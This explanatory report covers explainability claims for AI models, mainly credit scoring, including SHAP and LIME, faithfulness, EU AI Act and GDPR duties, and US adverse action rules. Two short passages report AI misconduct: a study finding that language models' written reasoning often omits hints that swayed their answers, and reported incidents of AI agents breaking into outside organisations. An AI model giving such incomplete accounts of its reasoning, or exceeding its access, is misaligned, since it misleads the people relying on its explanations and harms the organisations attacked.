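# Explainability claims in AI documentation and audits

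## What does it mean to offer an explanation as assurance?

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. An explainability claim is a statement to someone outside the development team that people can understand the system's workings or outputs, or that a given explanation of them is correct. Regulators, customers and business partners receive such claims along with charts, technical files and audit reports, and have to decide how much to believe.

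For example, a bank might refuse a woman a loan after a model it bought from a software vendor gave her application a score of 30, where the average applicant gets 60. She wants to know what counted against her, whether the facts were right and what she could change. The bank is responsible for the decision even though it used somebody else's software, and it wants to know whether the model is sound before it scores the next ten thousand people. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants to know whether the bank has the model under control and whether it turns people away on unlawful grounds.

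One explanation will rarely serve all of them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes local explanations, which identify the inputs behind a single output, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves overall. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators mostly need a global one. The bank must pass on reasons to the applicant, but it may not have them. The paper cites a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

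### Why a trained model is opaque

Lenders have scored borrowers with statistics for decades, traditionally using a logistic regression scorecard, which is easy to interpret. The scorecard multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. If the weight on debt is $\beta$, one more unit of debt multiplies the odds of default by $e^{\beta}$ for every applicant. Regulated markets value the scorecard because each weight corresponds to a risk factor that someone can audit, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026).

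Boosted trees, a common replacement, work differently. A single tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is income below this figure? does debt exceed that one?) that ends in a number. Training builds hundreds of trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their numbers. Anyone can read one tree, but income may appear in two hundred of them, each time combined with another input. No line in the file gives income's effect on the score, so there is no table of weights to show a regulator who asks for one. Neural networks are even harder to read, with millions or billions of numerical parameters in place of the trees.

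The difficulty arises because nobody wrote the model's rules. Developers choose the data, the form of the model and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the rules result from running that procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

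In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it proprietary. The model that the bank bought may well be both. A better contract can remove the secrecy by replacing black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, with white-box access, which includes the weights or the internal activity of the model. But it can't reduce the complexity, because a bank with all the weights still has several hundred trees to read.

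### Four kinds of explanation

The cleanest solution is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as loan files, and some evidence from lending supports her. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) compared three models on data from the Lending Club loan platform. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, which is 0.5 for guessing. Logistic regression reached 0.665, boosted trees 0.669, and an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up one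 plottable curve per input plus some terms for pairs of inputs, 0.674. They did not tune the models extensively, so the ranking means little, but the gaps are tiny. The gap was larger on a Taiwanese credit-default dataset, where boosted trees scored about 0.056 higher than logistic regression in the results of Kanziga and colleagues. Whether a lender loses accuracy by choosing a readable model seems to depend on the data, and on whether the lender tries readable models more flexible than a plain scorecard.

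Interpretability can also vary from one applicant to the next. Kanziga and colleagues built a hybrid model that adds a boosted-tree correction to a readable scorecard, and measured what share of each person's prediction came from the scorecard. They tested it on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, using bank account ownership as a proxy for the lending decision. Rural respondents fell in the opaque region 18 percentage points more often than urban ones, and people with primary schooling or less 32 points more often than people with secondary schooling. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which tends to rate a prediction as more readable when the scorecard's probability is higher. Even so, the claim "our model is interpretable" would be truer for some of these people than for others.

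When a model is too opaque for anyone to understand directly, a company can compute a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the fact. The most common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debts had been 15% lower. Many of these methods need only black-box access, so a bank can use them on a model it purchased. They don't show how the model gets from input to output. Barez and colleagues observe that attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that connects them to the result.

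Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to find what they represent and do. Researchers typically alter or remove an internal component and check whether the behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. This requires white-box access and considerable expert time, and the findings tend to be partial. A researcher may confirm one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that also contribute, and most methods for tracing such pathways account for one token (a word or piece of a word) of the output at a time.

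Large language models have added an easy fourth option, asking the model itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text reads like an explanation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how far it actually explains the answer. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in the prompts, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests that he cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The percentages depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates as much as 12.9 points apart. But by any of these measures, a loan officer who asks a language model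 why it marked an application down may get a fluent answer that omits the deciding factor.

### LIME and the Shapley value

Two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, turn up again and again in company documents. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For the refused applicant, the program makes many slightly altered copies of her file, has the bank's model score each copy, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and looks for a simple model that reproduces the scores:

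$$\text{explanation}(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \text{misfit}(g, f; w_x) + \text{complexity}(g) \,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is her file, $f$ the bank's model, and $G$ a family of simple models, usually weighted sums. The misfit term measures how badly a candidate $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copies, with $w_x$ weighting each copy by its closeness to $x$. The complexity term penalises complicated candidates, for example by counting the inputs that $g$ uses. The chosen $g$ is the explanation, and the applicant sees its few weights as a bar chart. The chart describes the bank's model only as far as $g$ matches it near her file. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

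SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the inputs, and the result to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ runs over every group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score one would expect knowing only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in the expected score on learning $i$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$, so the whole sum is an average over all the orders in which one could learn the facts.

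With two inputs, the calculation is simple. The expected score is 60 when neither income nor debt is known, 50 when only income is known, and 55 when only debt is known. With both known, the score is 30. Income and debt can become known in two orders, and each order counts for half.

| Order of learning the facts | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 to 50: −10 | 50 to 30: −20 |
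| Debt, then income | 55 to 30: −25 | 60 to 55: −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

Income gets −17.5 and debt −12.5. The two add up to −30, which is the whole distance from 60 to 30.

This adding up is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require of an attribution. The second is that an absent input gets zero. The third is that if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same, that input's share does not shrink. They proved that among additive attributions only the Shapley value has all three properties, and SHAP owes much of its standing to that proof. But many different models can produce the same division of the points. Suppose a second model gave an expected score of 42.5 on income alone, 47.5 on debt alone, 60 with neither and 30 with both. Income's change is then −17.5 in either order and debt's is −12.5, so the chart is identical to the first model's.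 Yet applicants with this woman's income average 50 under the first model and 42.5 under the second. If income and debt vary independently across applicants, half of her thirty-point fall under the first model comes from the combination of the two. The Shapley rule splits that half evenly between income and debt, and the chart does not show the combined effect.

Real files have more inputs. Schwartz and colleagues worked with 87, which form about 1.5 × 10²⁶ groups, so SHAP software relies on sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. A separate empirical literature examines how large the resulting errors are for SHAP and for LIME.

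### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed (also called fidelity), and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two. They describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

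Finding an explanation sensible does not show that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of user studies, and show why with an imagined tool that highlights words in a text, supposedly the ones that drove the model's answer. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

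Agreement between an explanation and the model's outputs is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Rudin again uses the example of a model that forecasts reoffending, this time from age and criminal history, without using race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation such as "high risk because the person is black" could match most of the forecasts and still misstate how the model computes them. More direct tests change the inputs. For instance, researchers delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

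Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is out of reach because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, including when a model's makers call it inherently interpretable. Some researchers had described attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words of its input, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether attention weights reveal the reasons for an output. A recipient should therefore treat "interpretable by design" as a claim to check, though the check is short for a model as simple as a ten-line scorecard.

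### Documents, audits, certificates and assurance

Companies present explanations to outsiders in several forms, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. Documentation is the company's own account. A model card is a short structured document on a model's purpose, performance and limits. AI laboratories publish a longer version, the system card, when they release a model. A company can publish either without anyone outside checking it.

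An audit is an examination of a system or its documents against stated criteria. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) compares this to accounting, where auditors review a business's statements and records to verify that they match what the business did. An AI audit can be carried out by a company's own staff or by outsiders. Staff can get the data but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders have less of a conflict but may not get the data. The result also depends on the criteria. If the criterion is that the file contains an explanation for every refusal, a file full of wrong explanations passes.

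Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. In European product law, conformity assessment is the procedure a provider follows to show, before sale, that a system meets the legal requirements. Either may cover explainability, and how much it then conveys depends on what the standard or law requires.

In this report, assurance means the grounds an outsider receives for justified confidence that a system has a stated property. (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* uses a definition that covers the techniques and activities of evaluation across a system's life, which is the work that produces such grounds.) Documents, audits and certificates can all contribute, but in very different amounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, accordingly sets out a scale of "AI Assurance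 Levels". Engineers often present the grounds as an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. This is useful because someone has to write down why a given chart is evidence for a given claim. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay in the AI assurance newsletter Burden of Proof, argues that SHAP plots in model cards look like evidence of compliance when nobody has stated the conditions under which the method is reliable, or shown that those conditions hold.

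### The chain from explanation to assurance

Suppose the bank sends the supervisor the chart with −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debt, as proof that it refused the applicant on legitimate grounds. For the chart to give the supervisor that assurance, five things have to be true:

1. The method is faithful to the model that it explains.
2. The bank applied it to the deployed model, the one that scored the application.
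3. The bank reported the result fully.
4. The recipient can use the result.
5. The property that matters, here a lawful and sensible refusal, follows from it.

The chain holds only if all five links hold, and any one can fail while the other four hold, so modest doubts about each add up. If, for illustration, each link independently had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. Good evidence for one link therefore provides less assurance than it seems to.

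Faithfulness fails, for example, when LIME fits a straight line to a model in which low income doesn't hurt applicants with debt below a certain level but severely hurts those with debt above it. This can happen even if the bank ran the software correctly, on the right model, and passed on all the output.

A bank can also run a sound explanation method on the wrong model, such as last year's version or a milder one kept for producing explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lender has a motive to do this, because an applicant could use a true account of the model to prove discrimination in court, and that confidentiality makes the swap easy. The paper proposes that the bank publish a cryptographic commitment, a string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. The bank would then attach to each explanation a proof that it ran a stated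 version of LIME correctly on those weights. In the paper's tests on neural networks with standard LIME, the proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Checking the proof tells the applicant which model the explanation came from, but not whether LIME's linear approximation fits that model near her application.

Reporting can also be incomplete in more ordinary ways. Rudin shows an image classifier whose heat map, a picture of the regions that mattered, looks essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A company that publishes only the husky map, because the picture is of a husky, leaves out the fact that would have discredited the explanation. Young's experiment found a similar gap in language models. By a keyword count, hints that had swayed an answer appeared about 87.5% of the time in the models' preliminary reasoning but only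 about 28.6% of the time in the answer text, which may be all that a customer sees.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on who receives it. "Income: −17.5" is of little help to an applicant who wants to know what to do before she applies again, and a counterfactual would serve her better. US law gives refused applicants a third kind of explanation, an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons for the refusal. Experts have limits as well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a supervisor could receive a complete and accurate description of the bank's model and still not understand it.

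The last link, from the explanation to the property that matters, is the easiest to take for granted. The supervisor's chart has no bar for ethnicity, which may be faithful to the model, since ethnicity is not an input. But this does not rule out discrimination, because income, debt or a postcode can carry much of the same information. The chart also covers only one applicant, while the supervisor is responsible for all of them. Finally, the −12.5 for debt shows only how the model treated this applicant's debt, so the bank has to check its repayment records to find out whether people with debts like hers really do default more often.

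## What does European law require companies to explain and document?

In the European Union, the bank that refused the loan and the vendor that sold it the model must both produce explanations or documents, for different readers. Most of these duties come from *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, here the vendor that developed it, from its deployer, here the bank that uses it. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems that count as high-risk because of uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and credit scoring. Others are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions.

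| Duty | Who informs whom | Applies from | Who checks the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11: technical file | Provider informs authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 | For most stand-alone systems, the provider |
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | Provider informs deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | For most stand-alone systems, the provider |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer informs affected person | August 2026, at least on paper | An authority, if someone complains |
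| AI Act, Article 53: model documentation | Model provider informs authorities and companies that build on the model | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office, if it chooses |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): logic of a decision | Company informs affected person | May 2018 | An authority or court, if someone complains |

None of these provisions mentions faithfulness or expressly requires anyone to test for it, though authorities can sometimes get enough access to do so.

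### The technical file and its assessor

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical file before it sells the system, and the file must show that the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the file's contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures will help deployers interpret the outputs.

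A vendor of boosted trees could cover the general logic in a few pages on the training procedure, with a ranking of inputs by importance. SHAP charts would fit under the measures for interpreting outputs. The annex requires metrics for accuracy and robustness, but these measure how well the system predicts default, and a vendor could report them all without measuring how well its SHAP values describe the model. The annex also requires metrics of compliance with the Act's other requirements. A strict assessor might include the quality of explanations there, although the annex names no metric for it.

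Providers of most stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring vendors, assess their own compliance. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called "internal control", for every category in Annex III except biometrics. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical file, and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. Providers of biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. They can also choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. AI systems in products follow the assessment procedure for the product, which may involve a notified body.

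Notified bodies and national market surveillance authorities have powers that would let them test an explanation properly. A notified body that finds the provider's tests inadequate must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand the trained model and its parameters. Once a system is on sale, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data, as well as source code if other checks prove insufficient. But supervisors have to decide to use these powers. If they don't, nobody outside the company might ever look at the documentation for a credit model that the provider assessed itself.

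### Two readings of Article 13

Article 13 sets out the vendor's obligations to the bank. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". As the provider, the vendor must also supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear.

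One can read this as a duty to explain. If the bank cannot find out why the model gave an applicant 30, it cannot interpret the 30, and the vendor has sold it an unlawful system. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, leans this way and lists explainability techniques as a means of complying with several parts of the article. Recital 72 in the Act's preamble helps too, because it describes systems whose design lets deployers understand how they work. (Bordt and co-authors doubt that post-hoc explanations could discharge such a duty where the two sides' interests conflict.)

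Others can read it as a duty to inform. The article's list of what the instructions must contain includes a description of the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose system lacks that ability would have nothing to describe. The same qualifier applies to information that helps deployers interpret the output. On this reading, interpreting a score of 30 means knowing how often applicants with that score default, for which groups the model makes more errors, and when to disregard the score. The vendor could provide all of that in a table without explaining any individual score.

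The duty to inform fits the wording better, because "where applicable" would be odd if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs. The article also ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations in one section of the Act, and the applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter. Under this reading, the bank may owe the applicant an explanation that the vendor did not have to make possible. A careful bank would ask the vendor to make it possible in the purchase contract.

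Under both readings, the manual must be "correct". If it presents attributions as the reasons for each score when they are poor approximations, it is arguably incorrect, which would put the vendor in breach. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring faithful explanations.

### The new dates, and whether Article 86 moved

The vendor does not have to comply with any of this yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

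Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption applies to a type and model, so if one copy is sold in time, identical copies sold later are also exempt. Lenders regularly retrain credit models, so they could lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

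Article 86 gives the refused applicant the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than a system for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

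The bank might answer that her score fell below its cut-off and that the loan officer saw no reason to override it. It is unsettled whether the bank must also explain why the score was low. BEUC, the European consumer federation, thinks it must. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that the explanation has to let people recognise infringements, such as biased data or poor validation, because otherwise they could not use their right to complain. It draws on GDPR case law about the word "meaningful", which Article 86 also uses. The argument is reasonable, but the GDPR promises information about "the logic involved" in a decision, and Article 86 does not use that phrase. BEUC asks the EU for guidelines on the point.

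The legislature postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, was not delayed. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right applies, and the *Article 13* page gives the two later dates.

It is much less clear that anyone can use the right in Article 86 today. The article applies to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also suggests that the right is not yet usable, since it releases their operators, including deployers, from the whole Act. An applicant could reply that Annex III is enough to identify the systems, and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 if it had wanted to. I give the second argument little weight, because the legislature also did not postpone the conformity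 assessment rules, which have no requirements to assess against until the postponed rules apply. The applicant probably has to wait until December 2027, or longer if her bank keeps using an exempt model.

Even a usable right would need enforcement. Complaints under the Act go to national market surveillance authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a few member states, including Ireland, Italy and Lithuania, had notified the Commission of their contact points by summer 2026.

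### General-purpose models

Large language models and other general-purpose models fall under Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. The developer must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

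The required contents include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the energy used. The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook the Commission published in July 2025, contains a form for recording them and marks which entries are for authorities and which are for downstream companies. The form has no entry on why the model gives particular answers, or on whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached them. A developer can therefore complete the form without making an explainability claim about any output. Developers that sign the code promise to control the quality and integrity of what they record, but no outsider has to confirm the entries before release.

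The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients.

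The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, lists the topics as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The two companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The reported topics do not include the explainability of a model's outputs, so the requests offer little guidance on what the AI Office would accept as proof of explainability.

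### Fines for misleading the authorities

A company that gives a national authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

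The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more power over some finished systems, mainly those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. The office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain it, and it can appoint independent experts. The experts could then test whether the company's explanation is faithful by comparing it with the system.

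A vendor clearly risks a fine if it knowingly sends an authority a chart from the wrong model. The case is harder if an honest vendor's chart is inaccurate because SHAP or LIME approximated the model badly. That chart may be "incorrect", but the authority would need to run its own tests to show it.

The fine for misleading information covers only replies to authorities and notified bodies, so it would not apply to the same chart sent to the refused applicant. Incorrect instructions to the bank would breach the provider's ordinary duties, which carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry this higher fine, so the penalty for a bank that gives an applicant a poor explanation will depend largely on national law.

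### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect them. A company does not necessarily avoid the duty to provide this information by putting an employee at the end of the process. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

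The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it claimed trade secrecy. The dispute went through the data protection authority and several courts. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose her data, the formula and the values it had assigned to her. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

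The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can contest the decision. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

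The phrase "actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. An account of last year's model, or a plausible description of how scoring generally works, would not satisfy it. Another advantage of a counterfactual is that an outsider can check it by running the altered file through the live model. But many counterfactuals may be true at once, so a bank could tell the applicant that lower debts would have secured the loan without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

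Companies can no longer refuse access to information outright by citing trade secrets. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian law that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a member state may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance with such a rule. A company that invokes secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

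This procedure can let an independent reader see the scoring method, which self-assessment under the AI Act does not. But it begins only when someone contests a refusal of access. The judgment also prescribes no technical test, so an authority that receives the formula still has to determine whether the company's explanation matches it.

### Fines over unexplained refusals

Violations of this right can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. Its software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, and the company did not adequately answer the customers when they asked for reasons.

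In a similar case in 2023, the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000. A customer with a high regular income and a good credit record asked why the bank's algorithm had turned him down for a credit card. The bank gave him general information about its scoring procedure but would not say why it considered him a poor risk.

Both authorities punished companies for withholding reasons, and neither had to check a specific, confident explanation against the model to decide whether it was false.

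## What must lenders show to supervisors and to refused applicants?

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to explain refusals in adverse action notices, which give the principal reasons. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would discriminate less, and that applicants who knew the reasons could improve their credit or correct a mistake.

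Bank supervisors want evidence that a bank has tested its models and understands them. They mostly ask about the model as a whole, so a bank can satisfy its supervisor and still give an applicant a false reason for being refused.

### From the score to the letter

Suppose the woman with the score of 30 had applied to an American bank with a cut-off of 48. Once her application is complete, the bank has 30 days to tell her its decision, and it must either give its reasons or tell her how to get them. It can't simply say that her score was too low, because Regulation B, which implements ECOA, rules that answer out. If the bank uses boosted trees, it might get from the score to the letter like this:

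1. The model scores the application, and the bank refuses it because 30 is below 48.
2. An attribution method such as SHAP divides the gap between her score and a reference score among the inputs.
3. The bank groups related inputs and ranks them by how much they lowered the score.
4. It translates the top few into phrases that an applicant can read.
5. It sends her those phrases, usually no more than four.

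Every step after the first requires judgement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these rules. The commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, largely lets lenders choose how to select reasons, and describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. Under either method, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

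The two reference groups can produce different letters. In the earlier example, the average applicant scored 60, and SHAP assigned −17.5 to income and −12.5 to debt. Suppose people who barely passed average 50, and the expected score within that group is 46 given only her income and 42 given only her debt. Averaging over the two orders as before gives −8 for income and −12 for debt.

| Reference group | Average score | Due to income | Due to debt | First reason |
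|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | −17.5 | −12.5 | Income |
| Applicants who barely passed | 50 | −8 | −12 | Debt |

Both rows describe the same model and applicant. Income matters less in the second row because people who barely passed tend to have low incomes too. With two inputs, she would probably receive both reasons and their order would hardly matter, but when a model has several dozen, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons appear in the letter.

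The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. SHAP meets this test easily for a traditional scorecard. If the score is a sum of points, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar{g}_i$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the reference group's average points for that input. (This assumes that the software fills in unknown inputs from the reference group without regard to correlations between them.) It is the same gap that the commentary tells lenders to calculate. But in a boosted-tree model, income has no points of its own, so there is no official result to compare SHAP with. A lender that uses SHAP there is relying on an analogy, although a fairly natural one.

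The main reasons for a refusal can also depend on how the lender groups inputs. An applicant might lose 10 points for income, 4 for each of three unrelated factors, and 3 for each of five inputs about credit card balances. If the lender ranks the inputs individually, none of the top four concerns card debt, but if it adds the five card inputs together, card debt comes first with 15 points. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't specify whether five similar inputs count as one factor or five.

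The letter can be quite short. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than the more helpful "too short a period of residence". It must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the link to repayment is unclear. But it doesn't have to say how much newer the car needed to be. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

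If a lender uses both a scoring model and a loan officer, the reasons it gives a refused applicant must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the officer's review, the letter must give the officer's reasons. A SHAP chart of the score would not provide them, because it explains only the stage the applicant passed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender refuses automatically because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that fact.

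The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score based on a consumer report to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision.

### Two withdrawn circulars

According to the commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requires faithfulness but provides no test for it. The CFPB came closer to a test in Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022). It said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It also said that lenders may not use an algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand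 their own methods is no defence.

According to a footnote in the circular, post-hoc explanations such as SHAP only approximate the model, and lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which might not be possible with less interpretable models. Of the US texts on credit notices discussed here, this footnote most directly addresses whether an explanation is true to the model.

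The following year the CFPB addressed vague reasons in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the circular warned lenders not to tick the nearest one if it was not the actual reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably need to say more than "purchasing history". In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the card company CompuCredit cut credit limits partly because customers used certain merchants, such as pawn shops and night clubs.

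The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes Russell Vought, the bureau's acting head, as writing that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

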